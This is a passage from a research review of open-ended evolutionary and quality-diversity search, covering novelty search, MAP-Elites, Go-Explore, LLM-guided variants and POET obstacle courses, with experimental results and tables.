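All these measures count genes, and Geb showed how little a count can reveal about what the creatures are doing. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead evaluate videos of simulations with a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text made by people. The model turns each frame into a list of numbers that reflects what the frame shows, so the program can calculate how much that frame differs from every earlier one. The program then searches for simulation rules whose videos keep producing frames unlike the earlier ones. The method found previously unseen creatures in Lenia, a smooth-valued relative of the grid simulation Game of Life, and grid worlds that the team describes as open-ended in the way the Game of Life is.

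*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to propose what a Lenia simulation should become next, based on what it has produced so far, instead of relying on a target written by a person. The model does some of the work that Picbreeder's visitors did. But the search chooses the rules of a world from outside, which differs from evolution inside the world. A result also counts as novel only if the model registers it as visually different, and a striking change of appearance may involve no new ability.

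Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code or its own. In each round the model develops a new warrior against all the previous ones, so the challenge grows as warriors accumulate.

The arms race made the warriors more robust in general but not ever more diverse, as separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Convergence need not mean a plateau, because a strategy can keep improving even as every run arrives at it. It is unclear how much of the similarity comes from the game itself. All the runs share the same rules, and if they also share a language model, its biases could push them in the same direction.

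### Why evolution levels off, and how to find out

A plateau in a simulation could come from its design, as it probably did in Tierra, or from its size. Only Geb has been tested thoroughly for the effect of size. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that help to build its network. He varied the length of the world from 10 squares to 80, which raises the maximum population from 100 to 6,400, and the limit on neurons from 20 to 160, with twenty runs at each combination. Complexity levelled off when he raised only one of the two, but kept rising when he raised both. Enlarging only the world would therefore have wrongly suggested that Geb had reached its natural limit. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites the study as evidence that computing power is part of what holds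 artificial life back.

The rise was logarithmic, however. Each doubling of both limits added just under two genes, and the fitted curve gives about 16 genes at the largest setting. Channon extends the curve to a world 80 million squares long, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, and gets about 53. A roundworm has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. The two kinds of gene are not equivalent, but reaching 20,000 on this curve would take more than 10,000 doublings, and no computer could hold a world that large. Novelty in Geb may well continue for as long as there is computing power to run it, but complexity grows too slowly to come near that of an animal.

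The measure can also create or hide a plateau. In Avida, complexity could stall while the ecology became richer. A slowing curve, such as that for bacterial fitness, can look flat on a graph, and Dolson and colleagues complain that earlier studies seem to have judged boundedness by eye. They recommend fitting competing curves and checking whether the best one has a ceiling, as Lenski's group did with the bacteria. A power law counts as unbounded under that rule but not under the 1998 definition.

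The finite memory of any fixed computer limits what it can hold. A finite run cannot show whether a trend is endless, so Channon recommends stating how far it has held, in steps, generations or world size. In Geb, scaling the two limits together took runs that lasted years, each with billions of births. Channon reports that no other system has been put through the same test.

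## Experiments with novelty search

Simulations like Geb produce novelty as a by-product of survival, and researchers have to measure it afterwards. Novelty search selects for novelty directly. Researchers can also apply it to ordinary engineering tasks and compare its success rate with that of a conventional search given the same amount of computation.

### The algorithm

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) used NEAT, the evolutionary method that also produced Picbreeder's networks, but replaced its fitness score with a measure of how unusual each network's behaviour is.

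The designer first has to choose a behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the spot where the robot finished and ignored its route. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Run a new network on the task and record its descriptor.
2. Measure how far this descriptor is from those of the current population and of the networks in the archive.
3. Average the distances to the *k* nearest. This is the novelty score.
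4. Add the network to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next networks from those with the highest novelty scores.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop. In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour *x* is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15.

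In a simple example, *k* is 2 and three earlier robots finished at (8, 6), (6, 8) and (20, 0). The goal is at (8, 9), behind a wall. The table shows how three new robots score against the earlier ones.

| New robot finishes at | Distances to two nearest | Novelty score | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0) | 10 and 10 | 10 | 12.0 |
| (20, 1) | 1 and 13 | 7 | 14.4 |

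A search that rewards closeness to the goal would breed from the robot at (8, 8), which is stuck against the wall, but novelty search ranks that robot last. The robot at (20, 1) scores well even though an earlier robot stopped right beside that point, because one visit is not enough to make an area crowded. Once two robots have finished at (0, 0), the next one to finish there scores 0.

The archive stops the population from returning to places it has already left. If 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, the program lowers the archive's entry threshold by 5%. If more than four networks enter in that time, it raises the threshold by 20%. Every network also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

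### Two mazes

The robot in the maze experiments has six sensors that measure the distance to walls and four that give the rough direction of the goal. A neural network controls its turning and forward motion, and the robot has 400 time steps to get through the maze. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing parents: by novelty, by closeness to the goal at the end of the run, and at random. They kept everything else the same and ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

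| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, compared with about 56,000 for objective-based search. On the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than random selection.

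Both mazes have dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal. In the hard maze, the true route first leads well away from the goal, so a robot partway along it scores worse than one in a dead end and is removed by selection. A map of where the robots finished shows them bunched in the dead ends when closeness was rewarded, and spread across the whole maze under novelty search. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition in both conditions, so a lack of diversity doesn't explain the difference.

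Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the result shows that objectives can fail badly on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are. They also gave the search a useful hint by using the finishing position as the descriptor, which they chose because the goal was to reach a particular place.

### A robot with two legs

Walking is a better test because it is a standard hard problem that was not designed to mislead objective-based search. Lehman and Stanley used a simulated robot with six controllable joint movements and no torso. Its network received only two inputs, which signalled whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial lasted 15 seconds or until the robot fell. The conventional search rewarded the squared distance travelled. Novelty search described each gait by the robot's position once every second, so two gaits that ended in the same place could still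 count as different.

Over 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for the search that rewarded distance. The best single walker went 13.7 metres under novelty search and 6.8 under distance-based search. As with the lunging robot in the introduction, the distance score favoured controllers that pitched forward over those that had begun to swing their legs rhythmically. More than 40% of the distance-based runs produced robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

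Novelty search has a real advantage on this task, which is of some practical interest, but 4 metres in 15 seconds is slow, about 0.27 metres per second. Results also varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 2.57 metres), so some novelty runs probably did worse than a typical run of the other method. Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out the usual aids, such as forcing the two legs to move symmetrically. The experiment therefore compares two weak methods without expert help, and it does not show how novelty search would do against a carefully engineered method.

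### How much depends on the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley then varied the descriptor on the hard maze. They first made it much more detailed by recording the robot's position at up to 200 moments instead of one. The search still solved the maze about as quickly with 200 positions, even though the descriptor then has 400 numbers and allows many pointless variations of route. Their explanation is that NEAT starts with small networks, which can't produce very erratic behaviour, so the search finds simple, regular routes first.

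They also made the descriptor cruder by laying a grid over the maze and recording only the square in which the robot finished. Only four of 960 runs, across 24 grids, failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Search with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, was only about three times slower than with the original descriptor.

Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley based the descriptor on the objective, using distance to the goal, and solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots that finish at the same distance from the goal count as identical under this descriptor, even if one is in a dead end and another is well along the true route, so the search can discard the stepping stone it needs. Lehman and Stanley conclude that grouping behaviours does harm when it hides stepping stones, and can help when it hides irrelevant differences.

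That advice is easy to follow in a maze, because any rough map of the floor keeps distant places apart. It is much harder to follow when nobody knows which differences matter, as in the search for a new kind of learning algorithm. A designer can use novelty search without knowing the route to a solution, but still needs to know what kind of space to search.

### Opening the maze

Novelty search failed most clearly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that a robot could leave and cross empty ground. Novelty search solved this version in 5 runs out of 100 and the search for the goal solved it in 2, but the difference is not significant. Inside closed walls, a robot eventually has to learn to steer around obstacles to finish somewhere new, but outside it can do so without learning anything about mazes, by setting off at a slightly different angle.

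Mathematical work by Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues helps to explain both the successes and this failure. Misra and Ray (2022) summarise it in *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* as showing that novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is very different from trying random networks, most of which do one of a few dull things, such as driving into the nearest wall. Sampling behaviours evenly gives rare ones the same chance as common ones.

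The average time to find a goal under uniform sampling depends on the fraction of the space the goal covers. If it covers a thousandth of the floor, a uniform sampler finds it after about 1,000 tries on average. If opening the walls makes the reachable area a hundred times larger, the sampler needs about 100,000 tries. A real search is slower, because it has to evolve the skill to reach a place before it can sample there. The 400-number descriptor was harmless in the closed maze, probably because the walls limited what a robot could do, however finely the descriptor recorded it.

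The same reasoning casts doubt on one of Lehman and Stanley's more ambitious suggestions. A beginner at checkers loses every game to a world-class opponent, so a score based on winning gives no guidance. They propose rewarding the program for losing in new ways until it runs out of ways to lose and starts to win. That may work if the descriptor distinguishes only a few kinds of loss. If it records whole games, there are astronomically many different losses, and the program could keep finding new ones for as long as it ran.

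### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal-criteria novelty search in 2010 to make novelty search work better in large behavior spaces. A solution can compete on novelty only if it meets a fixed minimum standard. The idea comes from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. Chromaria has the same kind of rule, and Soros found that evolution there needed one.

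In the opened maze, an obvious criterion would be that the robot must finish inside the original walls. This would turn the problem back into the closed maze, which novelty search can solve, but it relies on the designer knowing that the empty ground outside is useless. The criterion is also hard to set, because the search has nothing to choose between if no early candidate meets it. A designer who raises it step by step towards the goal turns it into an objective again, which can mislead the search in the same way.

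### Putting the objective back

Novelty search has another weakness that Lehman and Stanley point out themselves. Once it has found a solution, nothing pushes it to make that solution better, since a slightly faster walker may not look new. Many researchers have therefore combined novelty with fitness. Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, describe several ways of doing this:

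- add the two scores together with weights;
- treat them as separate goals and keep the solutions that make the best trade-offs;
- run novelty search first and then improve its results with a conventional search;
- let solutions compete on fitness only with others that behave similarly.

MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found for each kind of behaviour, also combines the two pressures.

In 2009 Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm. According to Lehman and Stanley, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. This is roughly what one would expect if novelty helps a search reach the right area and fitness helps it with the last few steps.

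Shahrzad and colleagues tested a different combination on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of numbers in order. The smallest network for four numbers uses five comparisons. Searching for small networks is deceptive, because the way to a smaller design often goes through a larger one, or through one that sorts some lists wrongly. Their method picked the best 20% of candidates by performance, then kept the half that were most unlike the others. They compared it with the same method without the novelty step, running each ten times for every list length from 5 to 16. The version with the novelty step found smaller networks on most of the larger problems.

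Novelty didn't make up for a poor objective, however. Shahrzad and colleagues first changed the scoring so that a tiny network that sorted almost nothing no longer counted as a useful trade-off, and then added novelty. Adding novelty without that change gave no comparable improvement in preliminary runs, and they left that combination out of the main experiment.

Novelty search did less well in a small test on simulated cancer treatment. In *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021) evolved six settings for simulated drug-carrying particles and counted the tumour cells left after three days. They added a novelty score at five different weights and compared each version with a plain evolutionary algorithm. The versions with low novelty weights were ahead of the plain algorithm at the fourth generation but behind by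 the tenth. The version with the highest weight never improved on its random starting population. The test is weak evidence because it used only 20 candidates per generation and three starting populations, but it shows that extra novelty can slow a search when the plain objective already works.

Woolley and Stanley raise a more general objection to hybrids, which is that restoring a misleading objective, even in part, can bring back the deception. The objection is strongest for a weighted sum, where a misleading fitness score can outweigh novelty on every candidate. It is weaker when the fitness search starts only after novelty search has reached the right area, though someone has to decide when that has happened. These comparisons used different tasks, budgets and competing methods, so they don't support a ranking of the hybrids.

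### What the method was meant to prove

Lehman and Stanley write that they would be "remiss" if a reader concluded from these results that novelty search is better than search with an objective. They argue that a poor result under an objective may be due to the objective rather than the algorithm, and that a search can use many other kinds of information. The hard maze supports their argument well, because the same algorithm with the same settings went from 3 successes to 39 when only the rule for choosing parents changed.

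The reply is fair, and it also limits what the experiments can show. One good counterexample refutes the idea that rewarding progress towards a goal is always the best way to reach it, but it takes much more evidence to support the claim in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that fixed objectives may ultimately limit what evolutionary search can achieve. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is best suited to tasks with a deceptive objective, an intuitive behaviour descriptor and natural limits on possible behaviours. The experiments support the view that it has an advantage under those conditions, and the opened maze is direct evidence that the limits matter. Their example of a task without such limits is pattern classification, because nothing like a wall or the laws of physics restricts a classifier's answers.

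That need for limits is a problem for anyone hoping for endless progress, because a search in a closed space eventually runs out of behaviours that differ in any important way. Misra and Ray's method uses novelty to pick unsearched regions of a mathematical problem, runs a conventional optimiser in each region, and stops when no new region is left. In an open space, a search can keep finding new behaviours indefinitely, but most of them may be worthless.

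Even the closed maze can supply almost endless novelty if the descriptor is fine enough. The finest of the 24 grids has about 16.8 million squares on each side, or some 281 trillion in all. A program could keep finding robots that finish in new squares for longer than anyone would run it, but each could only drive around one small maze. Lehman and Stanley make the same point, calling such results "underwhelming" to a human observer and leaving the gap between complex and interesting behaviour as a problem for future research.

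Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty should lead somewhere better because there are only so many simple ways to behave, so once a search has used them up, anything new has to be more complex. The experiments don't test this over a long period, because each run ended when a robot solved the maze or the budget ran out. The networks that solved the hard maze under novelty search had about 33 connections on average, and on both the medium maze and the walking task, novelty search produced networks with roughly a third as many connections as objective-based search did. Lehman and Stanley take the small size as a sign that novelty search climbs towards complexity more efficiently. The smaller networks are certainly good engineering, since they did the job as well or better. But runs that stop at about 33 connections can't show whether complexity would have kept growing, or whether the extra complexity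 would have been useful for anything besides reaching new parts of the maze.

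## Experiments with archives of diverse solutions

Novelty search does little to improve the solutions it finds. Adding an ordinary fitness score creates a different problem, because every solution then competes on the same scale. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, repeat Lehman and Stanley's observation that this is like racing bacteria and butterflies against bears, which does nothing to produce the fastest butterfly.

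In 2011 Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search with local competition, which scores each candidate on its novelty and on its performance relative to its 15 nearest neighbours. A heavy creature that outruns other heavy creatures therefore scores well even if light ones are faster. The method produced many different kinds of capable creature in a single run, whereas earlier evolutionary algorithms usually had to run many times to show much variety.

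Mouret and Clune found novelty search with local competition hard to predict, because a candidate's neighbours change as the search goes on, and the search can crowd into one region, leave it and come back. Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses a fixed grid instead.

### MAP-Elites and its ceiling

The user first picks a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight, which serve as the behaviour descriptor. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells. The program then follows these steps:

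1. Generate some random solutions, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its solution and make a random change to the copy.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

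Researchers usually judge the resulting archive by its coverage, the fraction of cells that contain a solution, and its QD-score, the sum of the performance scores in all the filled cells. The table tracks both measures across five robots on a grid with two heights and three weights.

| New robot | Speed (cm/s) | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | 10 | Fills an empty cell | 1 of 6 | 10 |
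| Tall, light | 4 | Fills an empty cell | 2 of 6 | 14 |
| Short, light | 8 | Loses to the 10 | 2 of 6 | 14 |
| Tall, medium | 6 | Fills an empty cell | 3 of 6 | 20 |
| Tall, light | 9 | Replaces the 4 | 3 of 6 | 25 |

Suppose nobody can build a short, heavy robot, and the best possible speeds in the other five cells are 12, 9, 15, 11 and 7. Coverage can then never pass 5 of 6, and the QD-score can never pass 54. In general, if *f*ₜ(*c*) is the score in cell *c* at time *t* and *f*\*(*c*) is the best score possible there, then

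$$\sum_{c} f_t(c) \le \sum_{c} f^*(c)$$

Once every cell that can be filled holds its best possible solution, further search can't change either number. A finer grid raises the limit on the QD-score, but not usefully, since splitting each weight class into ten would raise it roughly tenfold without making any robot faster. Adding features makes the number of cells grow exponentially. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) calls this growth a fundamental limitation of fixed grids.

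MAP-Elites searches well within its limits. Mouret and Clune tested it on small neural networks that detect whether eight pixels show an object on both the left and the right. They ran MAP-Elites, novelty search with local competition, a conventional evolutionary algorithm and random sampling 20 times each, with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites did best on all their measures, including the quality of the single best network, the only thing the conventional algorithm optimized. They attribute this result to deception in the task.

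The archive seems to have worked by supplying stepping stones to better solutions. Most of the best networks descended from parents with similar features, but the four whole lineages that Mouret and Clune traced often passed through distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as an early draft with preliminary data, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

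### A robot that recovers from damage

An archive can also be useful after the search has ended. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for unforeseen injuries. Its gait has 36 adjustable parameters. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spends on the ground, with five levels from 0 to 1 for each leg, which gives 5⁶ or 15,625 cells. The search tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot, took about two weeks on one computer, and left about 13,000 gaits in the archive.

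When the real robot slows down, it uses the stored speeds as predictions. It tries the most promising gait, measures its speed, and revises the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the broken leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg drop too. The robot stops when it finds a gait whose measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted.

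The team tested each of six conditions with eight separately built archives and five trials per archive, for 240 runs in all. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait that keeps three feet on the ground.

| Condition | Median speed after adapting (m/s) | Hand-designed gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
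| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four cases with unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. The hand-designed gait is easy to beat because it cannot adapt. A more informative comparison is with the same kind of trial and error applied directly to the 36 parameters without the archive, which did not find a working gait. The method also worked across 14 kinds of damage on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, and the arm usually recovered in less than 30 seconds.

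This is strong evidence that storing diverse gaits makes a robot more robust. A search for the single fastest gait would have discarded slower gaits that barely use one particular leg, which are the ones a robot needs after losing that leg. After the injury, however, the robot only chooses from gaits that the search had already stored.

Cully and colleagues stopped the search after it levelled off, when new gaits were rarely added to the archive, which by then covered about 83% of the grid. The exact choice of descriptor mattered little here, since even six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave similar results. But people had written that list, and all of its features described how the robot moved.

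### Go-Explore and the value of a good descriptor

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which works poorly when rewards are rare. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, traps and locked doors, was a well-known example. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) blame this on agents losing track of promising places and on random exploration, which stops them from getting back there.

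Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations in a video game. It shrinks each screen image to a small, coarse greyscale picture and treats screens with the same picture as one cell. The program picks a cell, restores the game to that moment, and takes up to 100 random actions. It stores any new cells it reaches and replaces the stored route to an old cell when it finds a better one. Because a memorised route fails as soon as anything changes, the researchers then train a neural network on the best routes, in a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action.

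"First return, then explore" tested agents on eleven difficult Atari games. The trained agents beat the average human score in all eleven. They beat the best earlier algorithm in ten and tied it in Freeway, where both reached the maximum score.

| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
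| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |

These results used no knowledge of the particular games, but the researchers then gave the program a better descriptor for two of them. In Pitfall, each cell was defined by the agent's room number and its rough position in the room. In Montezuma's Revenge, the descriptor also included the current level and the keys the agent was holding. The average score rose about fifteenfold in Pitfall, to 102,571, and about fortyfold in Montezuma's Revenge, to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Part of the second gain came from using the same information to decide which cells to explore next. Even so, adding a few facts that any player would notice improved the scores more than the program's earlier advance over other algorithms had.

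Restoring a saved game is a large advantage that a robot in the real world does not have. A version that had to play its way back to each cell, using the same game knowledge, averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. These scores are far below those of the version that restored saved games but well above those of earlier algorithms.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the archive on a task where a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. They compared Go-Explore with an algorithm that used the same cells but simply gave the agent a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. Go-Explore reliably found ways to reach all four shelves, while the comparison algorithm never found a reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used.

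Whether Go-Explore levelled off depends on the game. According to the first preprint, *Go-Explore* (2019), the version with game knowledge was still finding new rooms and higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge at a steady rate when the researchers stopped it. In Pitfall, the later version found all 255 rooms and came close to the maximum score of 112,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the end of the third level, which Ecoffet and colleagues count as solving the game. After that, the benchmark's time limit was the main constraint on its score. With the time limit removed, one agent often passed 40 million points after the equivalent of 58 hours of play. The score could apparently rise forever, but most of those points probably came from repeating what the agent could already do.

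### Descriptors learned from data

Since the descriptor matters this much, an obvious step is to have the program find its own. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes AURORA, an early method of this kind for robots, which alternates between two phases. The program first searches as usual and adds robot controllers to its archive. It then trains an encoder to compress each controller's raw sensor readings into a few numbers, which become the new descriptor. It recalculates the descriptor of every controller in the archive and resumes the search.

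*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that searching for diverse behaviour without a hand-written descriptor leads to a very small loss of performance compared with MAP-Elites using one. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, also found diverse behaviour without a descriptor written in advance, by deriving descriptors from how often a controller visits each state of its environment. They argue that hand-written descriptors confine a search to the kinds of diversity their designer thought of.

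A learned descriptor fits badly on a fixed grid, because its range has no set limits and shifts whenever the encoder changes. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) therefore drops the grid and has solutions compete within whatever region the search has reached so far. In maze tests with increasingly detailed descriptors, a growing share of the grid became unreachable and grid-based methods had more trouble finding stepping stones, while the gridless method was less affected.

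Removing the grid also removes the fixed limit on coverage, so an archive can keep growing. Growth is then weaker evidence of progress, because an archive can grow by adding solutions that differ less and less from each other.

### Language models as judges

Some kinds of diversity, such as whether a story is a romance or a horror story, are easy to describe in words but very hard to compute. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), one language model writes a new text based on texts from a MAP-Elites archive, and another answers questions about the new text's quality and type. The program uses the probabilities of the answers to score the text and place it in a cell of the archive's grid.

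The researchers tested their system on writing opinions about eating vegetables, and short stories about a spy and a politician that varied by genre and ending. Over 2,000 iterations and five runs of each method, it had significantly higher QD-scores than four alternatives. The advantage was much smaller when the QD-score was based on human readers' ratings. The system then got 0.772, against 0.767 for prompting a model with the same few examples every time, but the readers rated the individual texts from that simpler method slightly higher, at 4.1 against 3.9. They did not know which method had produced which text, but they were co-authors and colleagues.

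GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five forms and five moods and rated each poem from 1 to 10. The score was the sum of the best ratings in each cell, with a maximum of 250. After 200 iterations, the archive method scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 unrelated poems and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one seed poem. It still left some cells empty, including limericks. When the researchers also told the model which form and mood to aim for, the archive method's score rose to match that of simply asking for a poem in a random form and mood each time. The archive therefore added little to the score when the categories were known in advance and could be requested directly.

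### Results from 2026

Researchers have since let models decide what counts as new, without a list of categories. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), from the company Sakana AI, searches for recommendations, such as which company to buy, each paired with a written reason. A language model compares each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. The candidate enters if the model judges it new; otherwise it has to beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison. In tests on four kinds of recommendation, with 1,000 evaluations per run, the method usually built a larger archive than two simplified versions of itself.

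Ishida and colleagues argue that the search is open-ended because the same company can be recommended for an unlimited number of reasons. But their program favoured companies not yet in the archive, and no final archive contained the same company twice. At least in these runs, the number of companies on the list therefore limited the size of the archives.

Learned descriptors can also leave most of a grid empty. *Loreley* (2026) describes a system that evolves whole software projects and derives its descriptors statistically from the programs it produces. The system's archives ended with 14% to 17% of their cells filled. In one run on Zstandard, a data-compression program, 167 candidates fell into 13 of 64 cells. The researchers could not tell how much of this clustering came from the descriptor and how much from the candidates. They warn that coverage alone is no evidence that a descriptor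 separates programs worth changing further from those that are not, which a search for stepping stones needs it to do.

The system that proposes solutions can partly limit the search. In the Core War experiments described earlier, separate runs drifted towards similar warriors, possibly in part because they shared a language model. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) repeated the setup with four different models that exchanged their best warriors after each round. The mixture achieved a higher QD-score and coverage than a group of copies of one model with the same budget, which suggests that the shared model was part of the cause.

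A pretrained model can also make the search much easier. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, trained a model on recordings of varied robot behaviour, then froze it and searched over the 50 numbers that select one of its behaviours. On tasks with rare rewards, methods that searched over a network's weights scored close to zero, while the new method filled much of the grid with good solutions. The grid was still finite, though, and the search could only select behaviours the frozen model could produce.

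### The quality measure stays fixed

Most of this work changes how a search measures difference but not how it measures quality. The quality measure also limits the search, and optimizing hard for it can make the results worse. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model's quality scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but the agreement weakened for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rates highly but people don't. A longer search scored by the same model would probably find more of them.

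*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) goes further by having a language model write the measures for each robot task. The model proposes one test of success, three ways of scoring partial progress, and several descriptors. The program tries each way of scoring in a short run and keeps the archive with the most successes. The paper reports that it is easy to get descriptors that seem relevant, but much harder to get ones that also drive exploration and yield useful variety. The program can discard a bad way of scoring progress by counting successes, but it never revises the test of success.

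## Experiments with environments generated alongside the agents

Most of the experiments so far gave the search a fixed task, which limits how much an agent can learn. Once a robot crosses flat ground as fast as its legs allow, more training there won't improve it, and flat ground can't teach it to jump. An environment generator, the third of Clune's pillars, is a program that keeps making new tasks or worlds for learning agents. It could lift this limit by supplying a harder task whenever an agent masters an old one.

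The difficulty is choosing the tasks. An agent learns nothing from a task it already does perfectly. It learns very little from one it always fails, because every attempt gets the same score and nothing indicates which change would help. Even with a generator that chooses well, progress can stop because the generator runs out of distinct tasks, computing power runs short, the rule for choosing tasks starts picking useless ones, or the agent can't learn any more.

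### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2019), then at Uber AI Labs, generated obstacle courses alongside the agents that learned to cross them. The agents are small neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A few numbers describe each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

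The program works as follows:

1. Pair a completely flat course with a randomly initialised agent.
2. Keep training every agent on its own course.
3. From time to time, copy courses whose agents score at least 200, and change the copies at random, for example by making the stumps slightly higher.
4. Discard any copy that is too hard (the agent scores below 50) or too easy (above 300). This is the minimal criterion.
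5. Add the most novel of the remaining courses. Once there are more than 20, retire the oldest.
6. From time to time, try every agent on the other agents' courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

An earlier system that Stanley built with Jonathan Brant accepted a new maze only if some existing agent could already solve it, so difficulty rose only by chance. POET accepts courses that no agent can finish yet, as long as at least one agent gets far enough to learn from them.

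The transfers in step 6 can help in unexpected ways. In one run, the agent on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. At iteration 400, the program copied the flat course and added small stumps, and the agent on the new course kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of that agent moved back to the flat course and developed a faster upright gait, which eventually scored 349. When the team trained the crouching agent for 3,000 iterations without transfer, it never stood up and scored only 309.

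Wang and colleagues then tried other ways to solve courses that POET had created and solved. Training from scratch on the hard courses failed. Over five attempts at each of three courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. In another case of deception, the agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

The POET team also tried a hand-made curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps towards the target. It got as much computation as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the same target. It often solved the easiest class of target but fell well short on the harder ones. The team also ran POET three times without transfer, and it solved none of the courses they called extremely challenging, though it did solve such courses with transfer. A course counted as extremely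 challenging if its stumps, gaps and roughness all exceeded the values in a standard benchmark, by factors of 1.2, 2 and 4.5 respectively.

This is good evidence that a branching search can reach skills that a direct route misses. But the comparison favours POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum was also fairly crude, since it chose at random which obstacles to make harder at each step.

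Each of the three main runs lasted 25,200 iterations and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The team did not expect progress to continue forever in this world. The encoding caps gap width and stump height, so the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. The walker's fixed body also limits how wide a gap it can jump.

### Enhanced POET and a count of solved challenges

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle sizes with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The same kind of growing network generated Picbreeder's pictures, and in principle it can describe any landscape at any level of detail.

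Landscapes like these have no stump height to compare, so the team needed another way to judge whether a course is new. They described each course by how the agents rank on it. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but steps over tall stumps better than the others, so adding stumps changes the ranking.

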